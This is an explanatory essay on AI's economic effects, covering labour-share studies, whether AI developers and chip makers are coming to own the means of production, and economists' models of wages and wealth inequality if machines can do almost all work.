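AI probably didn't cause all of this. The study measures exposure to AI, not adoption, and the effects it finds begin in 2021, a year before GitHub launched Copilot to the public and well before ChatGPT. A 10% rise in output is also very large for such early tools. Comparing industries within the same state and year rules out a boom across a whole state, or across an industry nationwide, as the cause. But within an industry, the states with more office workers may still have coped better with the pandemic.

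The employment gains were concentrated in states where people changed jobs often. This fits the idea that a programmer can get a raise because she is able to leave, though those states may also differ in other ways.

*AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025) uses data going back to 2000 and finds that labour's share falls by 0.5% to 1.6% of its level each time a region's AI innovation doubles. It estimates AI's potential effect as a fall of 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points from an average share of 52%. High- and medium-skilled workers lost most, mainly through lower pay. The study tracks where people invent AI, which may not be where firms use it, so it is better evidence about regions that develop AI than about firms that subscribe to it. Most of the period it covers also came before generative AI.

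A later study by Minniti and colleagues (2026) found that AI innovation lowered employers' spending on high-skilled workers relative to low-skilled workers by nearly 7%. About half of the drop came from relative pay and half from relative employment. This would narrow the gap between the two groups, and it could happen whether labour's share rises or falls.

Chinese data point the other way. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share* measures adoption from the text of listed companies' annual reports and finds that a 10-point rise in AI intensity is associated with a 2.3-point rise in labour's share. The paper's explanation is that AI makes skilled workers more valuable. But companies that write a lot about AI may just be hiring expensive engineers or trying to please investors. The 2.3 points are also about 17% of the sample's average labour share, which means that average is only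 about 14%. That is far too low for a share of value added, so the study probably divides pay by something closer to sales. If so, a firm that bought fewer supplies could appear to be giving more to its workers.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to identify how AI adoption affects the firms that adopt it. It uses data on more than 12,000 European and American firms and predicts each European firm's adoption from that of similar US firms, so that one firm's good year isn't mistaken for an effect of AI. An industry boom on both sides of the Atlantic could still distort the estimates. Adoption raised output per worker by 4% without reducing employment, and workers at adopting firms earned more. The paper doesn't measure labour's share, which would have stayed the same only if adoption had also raised pay by 4%.

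### Call centres

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that an AI assistant helped customer-support agents resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains for the least experienced. Such a tool narrows the gap between novices and experts within a workplace, but it can also let a company employ fewer of both.

Demand for call-centre work is probably less elastic than demand for software. Few people will ring their bank more often because answering calls has become cheaper, so higher productivity is more likely to eliminate jobs. The savings go first to the companies that pay for the calls, which may pass them on to customers if competition forces them to.

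## Are AI companies becoming the owners of the means of production?

A growing number of firms rely on what AI companies own, but AI companies do not own most of what production needs. AI developers have also made little money so far. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest, together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and both made an operating loss. At that rate, their combined yearly revenue would equal about 0.7% of what US employees earn. Chip makers have done far better. Whether developers eventually do as well depends mainly on how long they can stay ahead of cheaper models.

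### The argument and its versions

The claim that AI companies are taking over the means of production usually rests on five steps:

1. AI takes over work that people used to do.
2. Production comes to depend on AI.
3. A few companies own the AI.
4. Everyone else rents it and cannot easily leave.
5. The owners therefore collect much of the income from production and gain control over it.

The conclusion follows only if all four earlier steps hold. For example, if dozens of companies owned equally good AI, they would compete for customers and its price would fall, even if production depended heavily on it.

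Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, makes a Marxist argument that machines copy the way people have already divided up their work. The idea comes from the computing pioneer Charles Babbage, who observed that once a manufacturer has split a job into simple steps, somebody can build a tool for each step. Babbage modelled his calculating engine on a French project that had divided the calculation of mathematical tables among many people. In Pasquinelli's account, AI does this to knowledge work on a global scale. A model learns people's know-how from the text, pictures and code they have produced. Its owner then sells that know-how back by the token, a small piece of text used to measure and bill usage, so workers end up paying to automate part of their own jobs.

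Timcke makes a similar argument about expertise in *The Enclosure of the Mind*. He writes, "Capital is gaining access to skill without granting labour access to capital." Companies used to have to hire lawyers or analysts to get their knowledge, which gave those professionals bargaining power. Now companies can rent some of that knowledge without hiring the person.

The claim about know-how is partly right. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, cites Stack Overflow, a website where programmers had answered one another's questions since 2008. The company sold AI developers access to those answers, relying on terms that many contributors had accepted before anyone thought of training data. But Furendal points out that one person's data are worth almost nothing until somebody combines them with everyone else's, so paying people individually would give most of them very little. Models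 also don't absorb all know-how, as the unwritten rules in METR's first trial showed.

Economists who study market concentration have a similar worry, without relying on Marx. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) start from the fact that a model is expensive to train but cheap to serve to each extra customer. Suppose training costs $1 billion a year and serving each customer costs $10. A developer with 10 million customers has to charge each of them $110 to break even, while one with 100 million has to charge only $20. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and check contracts, so a large developer can spread its costs over many markets. Korinek and Vipra fear that one or two developers could come to dominate the market, or that technology companies with power in other markets could absorb the AI developers.

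The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks AI companies already largely own the means of production, because the big technology companies control computing power, data and the routes to customers. The New Republic compares the owners of AI to feudal lords, with computing power in place of land. That comparison depends heavily on the fourth step, because firms can often switch AI suppliers, a choice medieval peasants seldom had with their lords.

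Furendal points out that nobody owns machine learning, which is a set of mathematical methods. A company can own a particular model and the computers that run it, but it usually can't stop a rival from using the same methods to build another model.

### Does production depend on AI yet?

The first two steps are clearest in programming. AI now writes a large share of new code, and METR had trouble finding developers willing to work without it. Programmers who rely on agents may also understand their own code less well, which would make it harder to go back to coding without them.

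Most of the economy is much further behind, since most US firms were using AI lightly or not at all in mid-2026. A firm can also depend on AI without depending on any one AI company. A bakery needs flour, but no mill has much power over it if several mills deliver to the same town. So the third and fourth steps matter most, and the answer differs between chips, data centres, models, applications and the firms that use them.

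### Chips and data centres

Chips come closest to fitting the argument. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for graphics chips in data centres in early 2024. Its share of all AI chips is lower, because Google trains models on chips it designed, and Amazon and Microsoft have also developed their own. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of chokepoints in the supply chain, warns that a large market share doesn't prove market power, because a company can also win customers by offering a better product.

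Nvidia has reported gross margins above 70% in recent years, which means that chips it sells for $100 cost less than $30 to produce, before research and overheads. Such margins would normally attract competitors quickly, but designing an advanced chip takes years, few factories can make one, and customers have written a lot of software for Nvidia's products. The big cloud companies are still trying to reduce their dependence on Nvidia, and they have the money and the incentive to succeed.

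Data centres are expensive but less exclusive. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Their combined spending could be as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025, and very few companies could spend on that scale.

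Even they now find the spending hard to afford. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that free cash flow, the cash a company's business generates minus its capital spending, has turned negative at Alphabet and Meta. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

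High spending keeps small competitors out, but it also creates capacity that the companies need customers to rent. If the four companies build more than customers want at current prices, they will have to cut prices, because an idle data centre loses value almost as fast as a busy one. Railway investors had the same problem in the 19th century, when many lines went bankrupt but the public could still use the tracks.

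Some of the apparent demand may also come from the suppliers' own money. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace links between about 9,700 organisations, and describes loops in which companies finance one another. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the investor's chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit, but has $3 billion less cash. In return, it has a stake in the developer that could turn out to be worth much more or nothing. Public documents omit private deals, so nobody outside these companies knows how much of the boom is financed this way.

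AI companies and their computing suppliers depend on each other. Korinek and Vipra worried in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to stifle OpenAI. OpenAI has since signed large contracts with other suppliers, including Oracle. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion of spending commitments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026), which is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. If Anthropic couldn't pay, companies that had borrowed to build for it would also be in financial trouble.

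### Models

The market leader in AI models has changed quickly. At the end of 2023, 69% of spending on generative AI went to OpenAI or to Microsoft products built on its models, according to figures cited by Korinek and Vipra. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was still about two and a half times Anthropic's, but a year later Anthropic's was 1.7 times OpenAI's.

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) points out that the two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. But even if cloud companies had handled all of Anthropic's sales and kept 30% of the money, its revenue would have been almost $12 billion, still more than OpenAI's $10 billion. This growth shows that a dominant developer can lose its lead within a year, but it doesn't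 prove that existing customers find it easy to switch, because some of it came from new customers.

Prices have fallen as well. Korinek and Vipra compared the market in 2024 to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price just covers the cost of serving one more customer. OpenAI had reduced the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months. According to Dina, aggressive price cuts again helped OpenAI win customers in 2026.

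Low prices today are weak evidence against a monopoly later. If prices never cover the cost of training, some developers will eventually have to give up or sell to a richer company. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals. Korinek and Vipra note that many online platforms also competed fiercely and lost money for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Timcke thinks AI developers are selling cheaply to make customers dependent, as railways and telephone networks did.

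A surviving developer could raise its prices only as far as the next-best alternative allows. In late 2026 the best models with downloadable weights were Chinese and some months behind the best models on the market. Amazon's Ergo, which also has downloadable weights, passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85% (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026).

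Suppose an attempt at a task costs $1 with Ergo and $10 with Opus 5.5, and each failure takes $100 of a programmer's time to fix. Ergo fails 35% of the time, so a task costs $36 on average. Opus 5.5 fails 15% of the time, so a task costs $25, and a customer would pay up to $21 per attempt before switching to Ergo. If a failure costs only $20 to fix, Ergo is cheaper, at $8 per task compared with $13.

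If the cheap model improves until it passes 80% of tasks, and a failure costs $100, the most a customer would pay for an attempt with Opus 5.5 drops from $21 to $6. The owner of Opus 5.5 loses most of its advantage even though the model is as good as before. This is close to what Pasquinelli means when he calls the income of AI companies a differential rent, like the extra rent a landowner gets because his fields are more fertile than the worst ones in use. He also calls this form of monopoly volatile, and the Marxist and mainstream accounts agree on that point.

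However, someone has to pay for free models. Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it earned its money from advertising and had little to lose, and Amazon can earn money from the computers that run Ergo. Such companies could stop publishing weights if their interests changed. A customer with free weights also still needs chips and a data centre, so cheap models may only move income to the owners of the computers.

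Entering the frontier AI market may cost less than people assume. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, spending on computing power for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year. From an estimated $130 million for one 2023 model, that trend would reach nearly $4 billion in 2026. But Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) says most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. That many operations would cost about $140 million on chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. Failed experiments and salaries would add to this cost. For the same 2023 model, Furendal cites an estimate that rises to $630 million once it includes staff.

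A developer's lead would last longer if AI sped up the research behind the next model. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which the developer with the best model makes the fastest progress and pulls further ahead. That developer could do so by using a model internally before selling it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use in June. For those two months it decided who could use the technology, and a company can have that kind of control without making a profit. The loop hasn't shut competitors out so far, but if open-weight models fell years behind instead of months, the case for lasting concentration would become much stronger.

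### Applications and the firms that use AI

A company that builds an application on someone else's model rents its main input from a possible competitor. OpenAI once gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which put their rivals at a disadvantage. Google and Microsoft have built AI into email and office software that people already use. AI Now says cloud companies have automatically upgraded business customers to AI features and raised the price. Customers put up with this because moving years of documents is inconvenient, so the cloud companies' power comes more from the old product than from the AI.

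Independent applications have little protection of this kind. So many new apps are competing for roughly the same number of downloads that the typical newcomer cannot charge much.

How much an AI supplier can charge also depends on the cost of switching. Suppose the furniture maker pays $20,000 a year for an AI system, and moving to an equally good one would cost $6,000 in testing and retraining. If the firm plans three years ahead, its supplier can charge about $2,000 a year more than a competitor before the firm switches. The premium grows if the system stores the firm's records and runs its ordering, because switching then costs more. It shrinks if suppliers adopt common technical standards, which Korinek and Vipra recommend.

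The firms that use AI still own most of what they produce with. The furniture maker has its workshop, machines, name and customers' trust, and an AI company doesn't acquire any of these by selling it a subscription. If good design becomes cheap for everyone, it will stop being a reason to choose one furniture maker over another, and customers will care more about what AI can't supply.

Some of the gain could go to people who have nothing to do with AI. Suppose AI saves every shop on a busy street $20,000 a year. If plenty of shopkeepers want to be there, the landlords can raise the rent by $20,000, leaving the AI supplier, the shopkeepers and their staff no better off. An economy can therefore depend heavily on AI while the owners of land, brands or licences collect most of the income from it. That would also lower labour's share, but the means-of-production argument would be wrong about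 which owners gain.

### Revenue, profit and share value

An AI company's revenue, profit and share value measure different things, though news reports often treat them as equally good signs of its wealth. Revenue is what customers pay. Profit is what remains after costs, and it is the only one of the three that adds to capital's share of income. Share value is what investors will pay today for the profits they expect in future.

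| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Change from the second quarter | almost +50% | about +47% |
| Compared with a year earlier | almost 3 times | about 12 times |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9 billion | about +$2.5 billion |
| Operating result | about −$13.5 billion | −$0.6 billion |

OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The −$13.5 billion in the table includes it. Anthropic's adjusted profit also leaves out about $3.1 billion of costs, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) says computing costs erased its profit.

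OpenAI spent more than $2 for every dollar it took in, but much of that went on research and future models, so it doesn't necessarily lose money on each sale. Its adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09 in three months. If both companies stopped training new models, they might well become profitable, but only until customers switched to a competitor's newer model.

Companies also often quote a run rate, which projects a recent period's revenue over a full year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, reports that Anthropic's reached $81 billion and that the company warned in its filing that growth may slow. OpenAI's was about $50 billion in October. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that this was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

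At present, much of the money that investors put into AI developers goes to chip makers and cloud companies, and customers get AI for less than it costs to develop and supply. Losses at OpenAI and Anthropic slightly reduce capital's share of income, while profits at their suppliers raise it.

Share values, however, have risen. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. It was seeking a valuation of between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion for the stock-market listing it planned for November. At $2 trillion, its shareholders would have gained about $1 trillion in six months, even though the company had an operating loss. National accounts don't count such gains as income, so AI can make its owners much richer without any change in the labour share.

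### How much do innovators keep?

Inventors and the companies that backed them have historically kept very little of the value of their inventions. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that US innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, counting only profits above the normal return on capital. They started with about 7% and lost roughly a fifth of their advantage each year as others copied them. Almost all the rest went to consumers through lower prices. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus extended the work to major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction.

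Anthropic's investors seem to expect something different. To give them a 5% return on $2 trillion, the company would eventually need profits of about $100 billion a year. If that were 2% of the value its models created, the models would have to be worth $5 trillion a year to the world, or about 15% of US output. That is more than Anthropic's own January estimate of what all AI might add to US output per hour after ten years. If the company kept 20%, the models would have to be worth only $500 billion a year. (The comparison is rough, because investors also expect a normal return on the capital they put in, which Nordhaus left out.)

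AI resembles the innovations Nordhaus studied in that competitors copy it within months and prices fall quickly. But his estimate is an average that includes thousands of small improvements anyone could imitate. Some innovators kept far more of the gains, particularly those with strong patents or loyal customers. His data also end before Google and Facebook became dominant. The average would be a poor guide to a developer that rivals could no longer catch, and perhaps already is for a chip maker with margins above 70%.

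Even 2% can be a lot of money for a few people if the total is large enough. The other 98% went to consumers because firms competed to sell them the cheaper goods. If the firms that use AI face little competition, their owners could keep much of the gains that used to reach customers, and workers would not benefit from the AI companies' share being small.

### Who owns the AI companies?

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its charitable foundation received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. Any shares issued since then would reduce those percentages. The foundation also kept the right to appoint the directors, so it had most of the formal control but about a quarter of the income rights.

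Court filings reported by the New York Times in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes and no seat on the board. Amazon is another large investor. Anthropic gave a trust with no financial stake in the company the power to choose a majority of its directors. At Meta, by contrast, Furendal notes that shares with extra votes let Mark Zuckerberg control the company whatever the other shareholders want.

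These links complicate the idea that AI developers are displacing the older technology companies. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power, owns part of it and competes with it through Ergo. Amazon gains as a shareholder and supplier if Anthropic succeeds, and can still rent out its computers if customers switch to cheaper models.

Staff have become owners too. OpenAI's employees received $2.6 billion of shares in one quarter, equal to about 25% of its revenue. The shares are pay, but they go to a few thousand people and turn them into capitalists if the share price keeps rising.

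Pension savers own a little of nearly everything through their funds. Suppose a fund has 5% of its money in a technology company worth $4 trillion, and that company owns a tenth of an AI developer worth $2 trillion. Someone with $100,000 in the fund has $5,000 in the technology company and, through it, $250 in the developer. If the developer doubled in value, she would gain $250, which wouldn't make up for a week's lost wages.

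Anthropic's listing would change this only slightly. The company hoped to raise about $100 billion, according to The Straits Times, so new shareholders would own between 5% and 7% of it. Most of the rise in its value before the listing would already belong to earlier investors.

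## What would happen to wages and wealth if AI could do almost all work?

If machines could do almost all work and build more of themselves, labour's share of income would probably fall towards zero, because machines can multiply much faster than people. Wages might still hold steady or even rise. Economists disagree about what would happen to wages during the transition, and about whether the wealth gap between the machines' owners and everyone else would keep growing.

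### When extra machines need no extra hands

Every wave of automation so far has left people with work that machines couldn't do. The economist Philip Trammell told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that even in US computers and electronics, labour gets about half the value once one counts the work that went into the parts and machinery. More machines have therefore tended to make workers more valuable. That would change if machines could do every job, including building and repairing machines.

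The simplest model of such an economy is:

output = A × (K + L)

L is the number of workers, K is the number of machines that can each replace one worker, and A is what either produces in a year. If A is $50,000, the economy looks like this:

| Machines per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $50,000 | 50% |
| 9 | $500,000 | $50,000 | 10% |
| 99 | $5 million | $50,000 | 1% |

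The wage never changes, because one more worker adds $50,000 to output however many machines there are. Unlike in the earlier examples, the return on capital doesn't fall as machines are added either. If a machine costs $250,000 and a tenth of it wears out each year, its owner makes 10% a year. Owners who reinvested everything would go from one machine per worker to 99 in about 48 years.

More complicated models lead to similar results. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of this research, concludes that fully automating production would greatly raise growth and lower labour's share.

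The fixed wage depends on the assumption that extra work is always worth the same. If land or energy ran short, each new machine would add less than the last, and each worker would add less too.

### Wages may rise for a long time before they fall

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study how an economy might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. They divide work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing each one requires. Machines take over the simple tasks first and move up the ranking over time. The tasks are gross complements, so having plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another.

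The table uses one of their examples, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2 and there are ten machines for every worker. Output and wages are multiples of what they would be if people did everything by hand.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
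| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first automation is very good for workers, who can concentrate on the tasks that slow everything else down. Beyond about 82% automation, too many people compete for too few tasks, and the wage falls by 85% while output keeps growing. At 91%, people are no longer scarcer than machines, so some go back to tasks that machines can also do, and everyone earns what a machine earns. The first four rows give no reason to expect the last two.

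The wage hits bottom before machines can do everything. With ten machines per worker it does so at 10 ÷ 11 of all tasks, and with 100 machines per worker at 100 ÷ 101, whatever the elasticity. Building more machines therefore postpones the fall, and Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and investment. They work through four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
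|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | Rise for ever |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within five years | Collapse sooner |
| Bout of automation | A large part of all tasks soon, and the rest only slowly | Collapse, then recover as investment catches up |

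Output grows about ten times as fast in the AGI scenarios as under business as usual. The figures of 20 and five years come from a range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023.

Whether wages collapse permanently depends mainly on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. Korinek and Suh think there might be, because the brain's computing power is finite. If there is no limit, wages can rise forever, but only if enough very complex tasks remain. New kinds of work don't prevent a collapse in this model, because Korinek and Suh treat them as new combinations of old tasks. Writing instructions for an AI, for example, combines describing a goal, reading the result and deciding whether to try again, all of which people already did.

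The model also assumes that a machine replaces a person equally well in every task it can do. Real machines would probably be a million times better at arithmetic and only slightly better at gardening. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, points out that people could then specialise in the work where the machines' advantage is smallest. On the most straightforward reasoning, he says, their wages would rise, but he also thinks wages could fall to zero.

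### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing will grow without limit. He calls some work, such as producing energy or advancing science, a bottleneck because growth can't continue without more of it. He calls the rest supplementary, which may include hospitality, crafts and live performance. In his model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

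If AI could do almost all work, the value of a person's work would depend on how much computing it saves. If the computing needed to do an hour of an accountant's work costs $40, no firm will pay her more than $40 an hour. The same limit applies to supplementary work, since firms would automate it if the people doing it earned more than the computing would cost.

Labour's share can therefore be no larger than human brainpower's share of all computing. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21 in 2023, equal to only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If computing power doubled every year from then on, it would match the brainpower of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers between about 2038 and 2045. This is very rough, because an AI may need much more or much less computing than a brain to do the same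 job. Restrepo thinks 10^54 operations a second may be possible in the long run, which would make labour's share practically zero.

Yet he also proves that total wages would never be lower than before AGI. If they were, a group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to.

This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh because the two papers use different baselines. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computers and no other scarce resources. In Korinek and Suh's example, full automation cuts wages from 6.8 to 1.0. Workers could earn 6.8 only because they had plenty of machines to work with, and they would earn 1.0 with no machines. People who left for a zone without AI would need land, buildings and equipment, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if such resources are scarce, though he expects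 AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. His result is therefore less reassuring for today's workers than it sounds.

His model also works only if the price of computing settles above zero. If that price kept falling, the accountant's $40 would fall with it. Trammell told Patel that one can read Moore's law as the value of a computation halving every 18 months. Patel replied that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, because better AI models had made more valuable uses possible.

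How suddenly workers lose out depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful but firms need better methods to automate more tasks, each breakthrough can eliminate a kind of work at once. Workers take an immediate pay cut when AI can do the last of their tasks, while those who still have tasks it can't do may earn very high wages for a time.

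### Why inequality might grow without limit

If nearly all income goes to capital, living standards depend on who owns it. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect ownership to become increasingly concentrated unless governments tax capital. They start from economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when extra capital lowered returns and raised wages, but will be right once machines no longer need workers.

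Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. It is probably above 0.9 for company shares, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares held by households and the poorer half own 1%. Much of poorer families' wealth is in their homes, which will gain little from automation. If capital took all income and everyone saved equally and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

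People save at different rates, and high returns widen the wealth gap that results. Suppose two families start with $1 million each. One reinvests 90% of its returns and the other 50%. With a return of 5%, the first family is 2.6 times as rich as the second after 50 years. With a return of 20%, it is 33 times as rich. The rich may also get better returns, because many of the fastest-growing firms are closed to small investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

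Trammell and Patel expect several things that used to limit inequality to stop working:

- Poor countries have caught up by combining imported machines with cheap labour, which would no longer be an advantage.
- Young people without wealth have earned wages and saved part of them.
- New entrepreneurs have overtaken old fortunes, but AI systems owned by existing investors could found the new companies.
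- Heirs have spent what they inherited. Trusts can already prevent that, and AI might make such arrangements easier to enforce.

How long fortunes last matters a great deal. In Moll and colleagues' model, a fortune lasts only 22 years on average, so inequality rises with automation but stays finite. The spiral Trammell and Patel describe happens only if fortunes last much longer. Whether they do depends on inheritance law, how heirs behave and whether states stay stable for generations, none of which follows from machines being able to do all work.

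One reader objected in a comment on the essay that human heirs might not end up with the capital. In a rapid transition, the reader argued, AI systems would understand the new kinds of investment better than people do, so the human share of ownership could itself shrink towards zero.

### Would capital really keep growing?

The blogger Zvi complains in *Dos Capital* that debates like this one often leave key assumptions unstated. Albrecht (2026) tries to state them in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the most detailed reply to Trammell and Patel. He accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will reach 100%, because people stop adding machines once the return no longer covers wear and tear plus the reward they want for putting off spending.

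The earlier example with an elasticity of 2 between capital and labour shows how this could happen. Suppose each worker produces $100 with $300 of equipment, equipment loses 5% of its value a year, and savers require a 3% return after depreciation. Capital grows until its return before depreciation has fallen from 13.3% to 8%. Each worker then has nine times as much equipment and produces $324, and the wage has risen from $60 to $108. Labour's share has fallen from 60% to 33%, where it stays. Capital would grow forever only if the depreciation rate and the return savers require added up to less than about 5.3%.

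Albrecht adds that rapid progress makes equipment obsolete sooner. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, so owners would need a return of 33%. This objection is weaker than it seems, because an old chip loses value when a new one does more work for the same money. Owners need a higher return, but each dollar they invest also buys more.

He also says labour would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. But they are perfect substitutes in the simplest model, and the wage there is still $50,000. Labour's share disappears in that model only because the number of machines keeps growing.

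Workers' savings could matter too, because they may be needed to fund automation until the machines' owners save enough to fund it themselves. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines when automation can continue without workers' savings. Suppose continued automation requires $26 of investment out of every $100 of income, and owners save 40% of what their machines earn. If machines earn $60 of that $100, owners save only $24, and workers have to supply the other $2. Automation that cut wages too quickly could then run short of money. Once machines earn $65, owners save the full $26, and automation no longer needs workers' savings.

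Land is a more basic limit. If growth needs land or minerals in fixed supply, each extra machine eventually adds less output. Korinek and Suh find that this could end in stagnation and a collapse in wages. Scarce land may therefore stop the owners of machines from taking all income, yet leave workers no better off. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources now earn only about 5% of world income, and do not expect them to become a serious constraint for a long time.

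Albrecht disagrees most sharply about taxes. If people save only when they get a certain return after tax, a tax on capital leads them to save less until the return before tax has risen enough to make up for it. Workers then have less equipment and earn less. In the example, a 40% tax on what owners earn after depreciation lowers the long-run wage from $108 to $77 and raises about $18 per worker. Even if workers received all of that, they would have about $95, less than they would earn without the tax.

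This is a good argument against heavy capital taxes while machines still need workers, though it assumes that saving responds very strongly to returns, which Moll and colleagues doubt. If the response is weaker, owners bear more of the tax. After full automation the argument no longer works, because in the simplest model the wage is $50,000 with or without the tax. The tax slows growth, as Trammell and Patel admit, but whoever receives the revenue gains.

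According to Albrecht, the economist Basil Halperin pointed out that governments could also tax consumption or land. Trammell and Patel had already argued that a land tax can't raise more than landowners earn, which is little for now. If machines and solar panels eventually fill the planet, they expect natural resources to earn nearly all income, so a tax on those resources would reach most of it. In January 2026 they added that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would do no economic damage in a fully automated economy. The tax would share out income, but ownership would still become concentrated, which worries them because concentrated ownership brings political power.

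### Work that people might keep

All of this assumes that machines take over nearly all work. The economists Jones and Tonetti doubt this will happen quickly. They measured how much automation has contributed to US growth over the past 70 years and used the results to simulate the future. In their model, automation speeds up growth, but "remarkably" slowly, because of weak links. These are necessary tasks still done by people, whose productivity improves slowly.

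Weak links can also raise labour's share, as they might for people who review code. Suppose machines do so much that labour's share has fallen to 5%, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and people keep the tasks they have left. If the machines become ten times as productive, output rises about sevenfold and labour's share rises to 34%. If they become 100 times as productive, it reaches 84%. But if machines could then do those remaining tasks too, workers would lose their advantage when it was worth the most.

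People might also prefer some things to come from other people. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this part of the economy the "relational sector", where the human is part of what the customer is buying. Imas told Patel that it could include a doctor who delivers a diagnosis and supports the patient while AI does the rest of the job. In an experiment he described, people would pay much more for a one-off art print by a person than for one by AI. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print dropped sharply, perhaps because buyers no longer felt a connection with the artist.

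Trammell shows that even a mild preference of this kind could be enough. In his example, a person's satisfaction is 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is machine-made goods and L is human services. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction as human services, but people eventually have enough of them. Labour gets 9% of spending with one unit of each, 52% when machine-made goods rise to five units, and 99% when they rise to ten.

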